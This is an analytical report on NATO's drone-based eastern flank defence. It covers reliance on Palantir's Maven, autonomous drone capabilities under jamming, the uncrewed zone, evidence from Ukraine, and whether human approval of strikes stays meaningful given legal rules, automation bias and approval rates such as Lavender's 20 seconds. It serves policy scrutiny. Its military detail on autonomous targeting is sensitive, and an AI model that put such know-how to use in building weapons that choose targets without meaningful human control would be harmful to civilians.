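Mosley said that if NATO went to war, it "would fight that war using Palantir", according to Harici. He meant this as praise, but critics worry about depending so heavily on one company. Palantir, which is American, supplies the core of the program, and NATO couldn't easily replace it if the price rose, the quality fell or Washington put pressure on the company. France and Germany have long resisted Palantir's software. According to Harici's account of the Times report, alliance sources said unease about the dependence was one reason NATO left the company's name out of its June announcement.

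The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, SIGNAL Media reported. France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, a deputy chief of staff of the French Army, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for something else.

David replies that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its version. NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centres, and controls the updates. Fiona Bradley of Palantir told SIGNAL Media that the alliance also owns the software. She probably meant NATO's own copy and what its staff have built on it, because Palantir sells the underlying platform to other customers.

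The second part of the reply is that Maven is open to other companies. NATO DIANA, the alliance's programme for start-ups, quotes David calling it "an open and extensible platform". Firms from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have already connected their products, and DIANA picked ten more from 425 applications. NATO's own people built more than 50 software applications in 2025 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

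The first argument is a good answer to the fear that Palantir could take or sell NATO's data, but a weaker one to the fear of being stuck with Palantir, because NATO can refuse an update but would struggle to write the next one itself. The openness may even make leaving harder, because NATO would have to rebuild each new Maven application somewhere else.

The Pentagon has already had trouble from depending on a single supplier within Maven. Its version relied on Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer,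 complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that new models take a lot of work to install on classified networks, according to CSIS. NATO's version supports models from several companies, so it could probably replace one of them, but replacing the platform they run on would be much harder.

NATO has given contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea for software to run its air operations, and will choose one of them after tests in its own networks, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. If NATO chooses Palantir for this software too, it will depend on the company for both systems.

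## What the drones would do on their own

As Schiff pointed out, NATO doesn't have the pilots to fly a million drones at once, so software would do most of the flying while people decided what each drone should do. According to TechRadar, software would take over "boring" jobs such as hovering over an area to watch for intruders.

NATO could train enough pilots for surveillance alone. The rough estimate for the whole border is 245 drones in the air around the clock. If each drone needed a pilot at all times, and each pilot worked 40 hours a week, NATO would need about 1,030 pilots. Defending against an attack would be harder to staff, because NATO might want to launch 1,000 drones within minutes, at a place nobody had predicted, and each would need its own pilot at that moment.

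The war in Ukraine suggests how many drones could be involved. Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, NATO's deputy military commander, said in July that Ukraine had produced 5,000 drones in 2022 and would produce "well north of 5 million" in 2026, according to Defense One's *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (2026). Five million a year is about 13,700 a day.

The number of drones one person can direct depends on how often each needs attention. Suppose a drone on a quiet patrol needs one minute of an operator's time every 20 minutes. One operator could then handle at most 20 drones. If an attack begins and each drone needs one minute in every five, the limit falls to five, and the other 15 have to wait. Better software would raise both limits, but operators would still be busiest during an attack, when delays do the most harm.

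### From steady flight to choosing a target

People use the word "autonomous" for drones with very different abilities. A small drone launched from a container in eastern Latvia would at least have stabilised flight, which means its software keeps it level in gusts of wind while a pilot steers. Most hobby drones can do this. If the drone can also follow a route, the pilot only has to mark points on a map. If it can search an area, a person draws a boundary, and the software plans how to cover the ground inside it and sends an alert when the camera picks up something like a vehicle. Software that coordinates a group can divide the area among ten drones and close the gap if one crashes.

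To attack, a drone also needs software that can follow a target or choose one. If the software can only follow a target, a person picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then keeps the camera on it or steers the drone into it. If the software can choose a target, it selects the vehicle itself. A bystander couldn't tell the two apart, because in both cases the drone dives at a vehicle with nobody steering, but only in the first case has a person looked at the target.

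Officials have openly included the less controversial abilities in the plan. Schiff mentioned following routes and searching. Sawser's slides mention "swarming" and "leader-follower", in which one vehicle follows another, so the US Army's engineers also expect machines to work in groups. AFP reported that Lowin said sensors would activate drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air defences.

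Schiff and Lowin have ruled out letting software decide to kill. Schiff left the decision to strike with people, and Lowin said any use of lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". The exclusion may be less firm than it sounds. Gent told C4ISRNET that one remaining hurdle was that countries differ on whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons or other effectors, which suggests that some of those involved want sensors to do so. In his interview with Manea, Rosenberg listed "autonomy authorities", meaning permissions for machines to act, among the gaps NATO still has to close. One entry in Sawser's slides begins with "Autonomous Sensing/EW" (EW is electronic warfare, such as jamming) and then lists anti-personnel, anti-armour and anti-aircraft systems. It is unclear from the entry whether the engineers want those weapons to be autonomous too.

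Officials have said less about drones that steer themselves into a target after a person has picked it. The plan probably depends on them, because Russia is very good at jamming.

### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which jammers can block. The link is often weakest as the drone descends towards its target, because it gets closer to the enemy's jammers while hills and trees come between it and its pilot. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so a drone that has lost contact with its pilot may also be unable to work out its position.

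Software on the drone can take over at this point, because it doesn't need the link to recognise a vehicle or the ground below. According to Trench Art, AI guidance can guide a Ukrainian drone to a precise hit after the operator has lost contact. Small short-range attack drones began getting it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists GPS-free navigation and guidance in the last part of the flight as functions that keep drones effective under jamming.

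The disadvantage is that the person who picked the target may be unable to call off the attack. If a bus stops beside the target vehicle ten seconds before impact, an operator with no link to the drone can't see it or respond.

A drone that loses contact before anyone has picked a target is a harder case. If it turns back or circles, the jamming has worked, but if it picks a target itself, it does what Schiff and Lowin have ruled out. So the better Russia gets at jamming, the more NATO would gain militarily from dropping that rule.

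### The uncrewed zone and its three layers

The three layers of the uncrewed zone are meant to work in sequence. If a Russian tank regiment left an exercise area and headed for the border, the detection layer would find it first. Drones would then track the vehicles and pass their positions to the weapons in the second layer, the disruption layer.

Those weapons are launched effects, one-way attack drones that explode on impact, and bomber drones that drop munitions. Besides hitting tanks, they have the tasks that Sawser's slides list for the disruption layer: neutralising enemy reconnaissance, jammers, drones and artillery, disrupting command posts, defeating long-range missile systems, delaying the leading units and hampering the arrival of reserves. Most of these targets would help Russia find and destroy the zone's machines.

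Rosenberg said that this would "pave the way" for the destruction layer, which combines long-range artillery and rockets with cheaper long-range drones and munitions fired from containers. He didn't explain the handover in detail, but drones can make vehicles easier to hit by stopping them. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 1,300 metres in two minutes, so a rocket that takes two minutes to arrive will miss unless somebody has predicted the tank's path or the rocket can correct its aim. If a drone has disabled the first vehicle on a narrow forest road, the ones behind it will probably still be there when the rocket lands. Drones can also knock out air defences that would otherwise shoot at the next wave.

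The destruction layer is partly crewed. Its tasks in the slides include holding the enemy's leading units in place, destroying the main body, defeating the reserves and launching local counterattacks, which would need soldiers. The artillery also has crews, although they would be farther back.

Besides attack drones, the equipment the engineers want for the zone includes anti-aircraft gun trucks, microwave jammers, robots that dig anti-tank ditches, drones that lay mines, and transport drones that can lift more than 300 kilograms. Containers near the front would hold munitions and decoys, so that NATO wouldn't have to bring everything forward in a crisis.

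NATO has not settled how deep the zone should be. Gent told C4ISRNET that the alliance was still using experiments to find the effective size, and that it varies with the terrain. The outlet reported that the comparable "kill zone" in some parts of Ukraine extends 15 kilometres or more. Sawser's slides put 150 kilometres next to "Counter Mass & Momentum", the effort to stop a large, fast attack, but don't show where the measurement starts. That figure probably includes the long-range strikes as well as the strip where only machines would operate.

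Major Eduards Šinkūns of the Mechanized Infantry Brigade told reporters in May that Latvian troops already train every day to secure such a zone with uncrewed systems alone. He described several layers of drones supported by infantry and artillery.

### Wearing down a larger force

The uncrewed zone is meant to reduce Russia's initial advantage in numbers before soldiers meet. According to Sawser's slides, the machines should defeat the first two waves of an attack, called echelons, in front of NATO's forward troops. Rosenberg compared this to AirLand Battle, a 1980s US Army concept for striking the rear waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front.

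A simple model shows why reducing the number of attackers could help so much. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued around the start of the First World War that when both sides fire aimed shots, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. A larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In an illustrative case, 60 NATO vehicles in prepared positions face 300 Russian ones, and each NATO vehicle is four times as effective as a Russian one.

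- Strength of the 60 NATO vehicles: 4 × 60² = 14,400
- Strength of 300 Russian vehicles: 300² = 90,000
- Strength of the 120 left if the zone destroys 180: 120² = 14,400

The NATO vehicles would lose to all 300 attackers, destroying only about 25 of them, but would be evenly matched against 120. If the zone destroyed only 90, the remaining 210 would still have about three times NATO's strength. The model leaves out terrain, aircraft and morale, and most units retreat long before they lose every vehicle. Still, it suggests that a zone that works moderately well could leave the soldiers behind it in serious trouble.

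Murray told C4ISRNET that he also wants to exhaust the first wave of attackers so that Russia has to replace it with the next, because troops are "really vulnerable" during such a change. He expects ditches and other obstacles to help make up for NATO's smaller numbers.

The machines could cause losses even when they don't hit anything. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Blanco, 2026), a US Army article about V Corps, describes a dilemma for the attacker, who can either spend expensive munitions on cheap uncrewed systems or leave them alone and risk exposing his troops. However, Russia could use its own cheap drones against the machines instead.

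### What autonomous drones have done in Ukraine

In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance, or 0.5%, although the real number might have been much higher. An analyst named Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. Each would be three or four times as likely to hit its target as a drone that a pilot steers all the way. If so, converting half its drones would give Ukraine 2 to 2.5 times as many hits from the same total.

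Drone numbers had grown by 2026. Rozouvan reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet is a loitering munition, an attack drone that can circle while it waits for a target, and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. It has an AI-enabled camera system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously.

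This count of drones launched is the best evidence that highly autonomous drones are in use on a large scale, but it comes from an unnamed defence source. It is not known how many of the drones hit something, or how often the operators let the software choose the target.

Older assessments were more sceptical. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The Hornet seems to have at least the technical ability to do more than that, but in March 2026 KSE Institute still described military AI in Ukraine as mainly human-in-the-loop. Ukraine's experience therefore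 supports the plan's use of software to follow a target that a person has chosen, but gives little evidence about letting software choose targets.

Air defence is a useful test because countering drones is EFDI's first goal. In a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted in June, Maria Varenikova wrote that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. The software locks on to the Shahed and completes the attack without further human intervention. Dozens of strikes in about seven months is very few, given that Russia often attacks Ukraine with hundreds of drones in a single night. Interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a target were still a future possibility.

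Many of the people who describe these successes stand to gain from them. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*, from May 2026, reports growing evidence of large-scale AI use, along with Ukraine's offer to share its data with Britain. Its figure of 35,000 Russians killed or severely wounded a month covers drones in general, so it doesn't show what AI contributed. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, written for a Ukrainian outlet, repeats the Forces News report, so the two articles are not independent evidence. It adds that the AI works in the last several hundred metres of the flight. Companies have an interest too. KSE Institute estimates that Ukrainian defence technology firms raised at least $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments going to AI and software.

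### Positions taken by machines alone

On 13 April 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had for the first time captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russians surrendered and no Ukrainian infantry took part. A few weeks later, Gent cited press reports of the operation as proof that the uncrewed zone was not science fiction.

The evidence that Ukraine captured a Russian position with only drones and robots is fairly weak. Zelensky announced it in a speech to weapons manufacturers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first*. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said the announcement was mainly a PR move, and the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor could not establish which operation he meant. But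 reports of several attacks by machines alone had appeared since the summer of 2025, and a video from January 2026 showed Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot. The capture is therefore plausible, though it may not have been the first.

People can still control an attack that uses no infantry. Ground robots are usually steered remotely, and Zelensky did not claim that the ones in this attack had acted on their own. The operation supports Gent's argument that machines can do dangerous work in place of soldiers, but it is not evidence that software can run a battle.

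Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 240 a day, according to a figure from Zelensky cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Many of these missions were probably deliveries of ammunition and food or evacuations of wounded soldiers, which ground robots do much more often than assaults. This work is valuable where any vehicle may draw fire, but it is little evidence of how robots would cope with a tank attack.

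### Whether the results would carry over to an invasion

Rosenberg wants NATO to plan for a fast land grab, but most of the evidence for the uncrewed zone comes from a slow war of attrition. In 2022, when Russian columns drove towards Kyiv, Ukraine made only 5,000 drones. Nobody has yet seen a dense network of drones face the opening attack of a large army.

The main difference from Ukraine is speed. A column moving at 40 kilometres an hour would cross a zone 15 kilometres deep in less than 25 minutes and cover 150 kilometres in almost four hours. Mines, ditches and drones would slow it down, but only if they were already in place. Crews in Ukraine have had years to learn where the enemy hides and which roads it uses, but NATO's crews would have to get everything right on the first day, possibly while their governments were still debating whether they were at war.

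*Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 soldiers, officials, volunteers and business people. It found that Ukraine had turned to drones largely because it lacked artillery ammunition, and that its army was fighting mainly on the defensive. Defence is also EFDI's first task, so that part of Ukraine's experience applies well to NATO's plan. But the paper credits the results to the people around the drones, including civilian volunteers who build them in workshops without pay. It would be much harder for NATO to recreate that workforce in peacetime than to buy the same drones.

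Russia would also adapt. In Ukraine, it often takes only weeks for one side to find a problem, fix it and meet a new countermeasure, according to Matlack and colleagues. A drone that NATO buys in 2027 and stores until 2029 might be obsolete by then. New software can fix some of this, but not a radio or a camera that Russia has learned to defeat. A volunteer pilot told the researchers that old models still worked in quieter sectors, but drones facing an invasion would probably not be in one.

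The zone's fixed parts are another weakness. An American air defence officer named Noble, quoted by DVIDS, the US military's media service, said that Ukraine had shown how vulnerable static assets are and that NATO must start to "outpace" its enemies' adaptation. Russia would have years of peace to map the towers and containers along the border, and could attack them first.

Stocks could also run out quickly. In August 2025, after reports that Germany was aiming for 8,300 drone systems, the analyst Tollast said that a few thousand small drones and loitering munitions "would just last days in a war like Ukraine", according to RUSI's *German Military Targets 8,300 Drone Systems, Lagging NATO Allies* (2025). If each system were a single drone, Ukraine would make that many in about 15 hours at its 2026 rate. NATO may need fewer drones than Ukraine because it has far more aircraft and artillery,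 but nobody has published an estimate of how many the uncrewed zone would use in a day.

### What would still take soldiers

Ground robots are the least mature machines in the plan, which is why Rosenberg wants to save soldiers for the advance. A robot on tracks may get stuck at a ditch or fallen tree that a drone could fly over, and need a person to free it. Even a robot that reaches an enemy trench can't easily search the bunkers, treat the wounded or decide what to do with a family hiding in a cellar.

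The planners answer most of these doubts by saying they never meant the machines to win alone. "EFDI does not replace tanks, artillery, fighter aircraft, or soldiers", Major Matt Blubaugh, a spokesman for US Army Europe and Africa, said in a comment The Next Web published. He said it should preserve their combat power and give commanders more time. V Corps is likewise pairing drones with Apache helicopters and keeping its HIMARS rocket launchers, according to Blanco.

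NATO's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, also combines old and new weapons in a draft strategy that Bloomberg saw in October. Land forces and EFDI's drones would block an incursion together. NATO would then regain freedom of manoeuvre, destroy Russia's command posts and try to win quickly, according to The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026).

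This is a good answer to the fear that NATO is replacing its armies with gadgets, but it helps less with the first hours of an attack, when the tanks and most of the soldiers might still be on their way. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch research institute, argues that NATO's current deployments in the Baltic states could make a quick Russian seizure easier, because constant surveillance exposes them and gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. It recommends dispersed systems that are hard to detect and a limited but credible human presence. Soldiers near the border would also make an attack politically riskier for Russia, since governments could treat the loss of a few hundred robots as damage to property, but not the deaths of their troops.

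Keeping both soldiers and machines costs money, and The Straits Times reports that allies already disagree over how to divide their budgets between tanks and newer technology. A country that cut an armoured brigade to pay for drones would weaken the force that the uncrewed zone is supposed to protect.

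## How a person decides on a strike

The officers behind EFDI have promised that people will decide what its drones strike. TechRadar described this as people having the final say on a strike, but Schiff said, more loosely, that "the humans are deciding what the drone does". The OECD's database entry and Novinky's Czech article *Umělá inteligence zamíří do dronů NATO* repeat the promise from press coverage and add no detail.

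An officer can decide what a drone does by approving each target before the drone attacks, or by sending it to a forest with orders to hit any tank it finds. Lowin's statement that lethal weapons would always be "under human responsibility" allows even looser control, since a commander is responsible for a minefield without approving each explosion. The text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance promises "AI-accelerated decision-making" and says the force that can "decide faster" has the advantage, but it doesn't mention anyone approving a strike.

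### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can choose and attack targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the operator is overloaded or cut off and does nothing, because an on-the-loop weapon will still fire and an in-the-loop weapon will not.

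Most of the systems officials have described would keep a human in the loop. A rocket crew that receives a target from a neighbour's drone would still need a commander's approval, and a person would choose the vehicle before an attack drone steered itself into it. Air defence looks closer to having a human on the loop. Lowin spoke of sensors activating automatic air defences. If an interceptor launches as soon as a radar detects something, the person watching can only stop it.

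The equipment alone may not show which arrangement is in use. Tan explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that some weapons that could select and attack targets on their own are used as semi-autonomous weapons only because of policy. A government could therefore order a switch from a human in the loop to a human on the loop for such a weapon without buying anything new.

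### What one approval could cover

Suppose a drone finds six trucks on a road near a Latvian village, and an officer approves an attack. The approval might cover only the truck on the officer's screen. It might cover all six, although one could be carrying wounded soldiers. Or it might let the drones attack any vehicle on that stretch of road for the next hour. Officials haven't said which kind of approval they mean.

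Approving a whole area of the uncrewed zone for strikes could endanger civilians, though it would be tempting because NATO would have no troops there to hit by mistake. On the first day of an attack on Latvia, the roads could be full of families driving west, in the same direction as the Russian columns. A Latvian commander told C4ISRNET that no vehicles move in Ukraine's grey zone, the ground between the two armies, because "any movement is destroyed", but most civilians left that ground long ago.

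The situation can also change after a person approves a strike. If a drone takes five minutes to arrive, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour will have travelled more than 3 kilometres and might be outside a school. Its crew might also have surrendered. A second approval just before impact would reduce this risk, but it needs a working link, which Russia would try to jam.

### What the law of war requires

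The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and, if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

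The treaty also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In 2019, the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

These rules don't require a person to approve every shot. An officer could perhaps meet the duty to verify by checking that a road contains only military vehicles and then releasing several drones against them. This becomes harder to justify as the area grows and more time passes since the check. The treaty also forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town or village as if they were one, so an approval for "everything in the village" would probably be illegal.

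The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet when a drone has lost contact. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition can circle for much longer. If a commander released one without a time limit, a lawyer would want to know why.

According to a Small Wars Journal (2026) article, commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but accountability becomes less clear when software selects the target. The engineers, the manufacturer and the state that authorised the weapon also contributed to the result. An officer who had ten seconds to review the target before signing would be responsible on paper, perhaps unfairly.

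### NATO's principles and American policy

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, people must use AI with appropriate judgement and care, and humans must be clearly responsible for it. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

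A human on the loop could satisfy all six principles. Each ally has to turn these general principles into orders and training, and progress is uneven. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, describes patchy adoption of military AI among European allies and urges them to speed up its "coherent and safe deployment" so that they can manage without the United States.

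American policy is more specific. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let their users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. According to a department summary, those who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The directive permits autonomous weapons, although most first need a special review by senior officials.

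The directive also partly answers the questions EFDI leaves open. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack single targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so one approval could cover all six trucks. If the weapon can't keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for new instructions. The first version of the directive, from 2012, also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing a new target after losing communications. If EFDI's designers adopted these rules, a drone that had lost contact could finish its attack on the six trucks but couldn't choose another target.

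The directive is looser for defence against incoming weapons. A weapon that protects a base or a ship can skip that special review if it selects and engages only objects, not people, and a person supervises it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. This exception covers attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle one threat at a time.

These rules may change soon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon has updated it since (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

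CSIS wants the new version to treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would make sense for EFDI because the software that finds targets, ranks them and proposes weapons may influence what NATO strikes more than any single drone does, even if a person approves every launch.

Senator Ruben Gallego is worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Congress may also put some of the rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't explain what that judgement would involve. The bill had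 not reached the Senate floor when the article was published.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes more practical requirements in the proposal. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records could be the most useful part, because they would let investigators see whether an officer had opened the video before pressing "approve" and how long it stayed open.

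### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their expert group had a mandate to work on a text until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The 128 states parties at the conference in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

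The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States as well as Russia. Decisions needed consensus, so a large majority in favour of a treaty wasn't enough. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters partway through the conference. Belgium, a NATO member, was among seven countries that wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year.

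The states did agree "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding. Adamowski expects EFDI's first counter-drone capability in 2027, so it will almost certainly be in use before any new treaty takes effect.

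### How many people it would take

The number of people needed to approve strikes is easy to underestimate. If 1,000 drones each sent two requests an hour and a person needed one minute to judge each request, there would be 2,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 33 people constantly busy. Covering those 33 positions around the clock would take about 140 people working 40 hours a week.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

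| Change to the example | People deciding at any moment |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Each request gets 30 seconds | 17 |
| A second person checks every request | 67 |
| Each drone sends a request every five minutes | 200 |
| One approval covers ten targets and still takes a minute | 3 |

Letting one approval cover a group of targets can save short-staffed commanders the most time, but it also does the most damage when the approval is wrong.

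Requests would come in bursts. If 200 drones found targets in the same minute, 33 people would need about six minutes to review them all. That is longer than the three to five minutes from detection to strike in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's text, so some targets would already have moved.

The officer can use only part of the time limit to decide. If checking and sending the report takes 30 seconds and the weapon takes two minutes to arrive, a three-minute limit leaves the officer 30 seconds. A five-minute limit leaves two and a half minutes, enough to look at the video again or ask a lawyer a short question.

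Not every strike has to happen within three to five minutes. The figure appears in a passage about how hard it has become for armies to hide. A rocket launcher that fires and drives off may well have to be hit that quickly, but a column of tanks that will spend an hour on the same road doesn't. An officer who approves a strike on the column in 30 seconds is probably hurrying because many other requests are waiting.

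### How people treat a machine's advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer that was usually right, which warned them of problems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students who had no computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

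Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to the one EFDI's operators would face. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which was actually random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. But they had only an uncertain memory to go on, so an officer with live video would have more reason to disagree with the AI.

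Time pressure seems to make people rely more on automation. In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that this greater reliance improved people's results because the automated aid they used was very reliable. Relying on software in a hurry could therefore lead to better strikes if the software is good, although it produces bad ones when the software is poor.

How much people know about AI affects how far they trust its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The study did not use a military sample, and trained officers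 might do better. Still, it suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to trust AI too much.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide and trusted the system's classification. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are badly suited to watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in within seconds. He thought they needed much more demanding training to do it well.

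In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's own system correctly showed it climbing. Better use of the system's data might have saved the people on board.

### Whether approval would become a formality

Critics can point to wars in which people already approve targets very quickly. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts examined each target independently. The same year, an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that Maven allowed him to sign off on up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cut the time for each from two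 minutes to as little as 45 seconds.

American commanders have given the same assurance about the Iran war as about EFDI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of them long before, so the pace doesn't prove that approvals were rushed. But the assurance, even if true, doesn't show how much thought goes into each decision.

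The Small Wars Journal article describes how better systems could increase the pressure on armies to use them and make it harder to keep people involved in the decision. This could happen in the uncrewed zone too, because an officer who has seen 200 correct requests in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one.

Officers who favour AI reply that people decide badly when they lack information. Adam Ropelewski argues in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that AI can reduce commanders' workload and help them make faster, better-informed decisions. Ropelewski also warns that relying too much on its recommendations could weaken leaders' initiative. The Tornado case supports the argument for better information. The Patriot crew had poor contact with other units, and a network that showed them the aircraft's route home might have stopped them from firing.

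Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from personal experience that AI should act as an adviser. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was near. The platoon hit the wrong location and wounded two people on its own side. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to decide because AI lacks the judgement needed to understand a chaotic fight on the ground. A fair objection is that the 2009 mistake was itself a failure of human judgement.

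Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitudes or the open ocean. The uncrewed zone would be less cluttered than a city, particularly if NATO could move civilians out first, but it would still contain farms, forests and soldiers trying to surrender.

The argument for removing people from the decision to fire is much stronger when the target is an incoming drone. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If 20 arrive together, a single operator has five seconds for each, and less once the interceptors' flight time is counted. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives 36 seconds after a sensor detects it 1 kilometre away. Requiring a separate approval for each drone could mean that most get through.

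Mistakes are also usually less serious when the target is a drone, because it has nobody on board and an interceptor costs far less than a missile. NATO could reasonably require a person to approve each strike on the ground and let air defence crews supervise automatic fire during a mass attack. It would need to state this difference publicly, because "people have the final say" suggests a stricter rule.

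Even when the target is in the air, it can be worth taking a few seconds for a person to check it. A light aircraft with a broken transponder can fly low over Latvia at about the same speed as a Shahed drone, and the two may look similar on radar. An operator with a clear camera picture would see the cockpit windows, which a Shahed doesn't have.

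## Which governments let their weapons fire, and when

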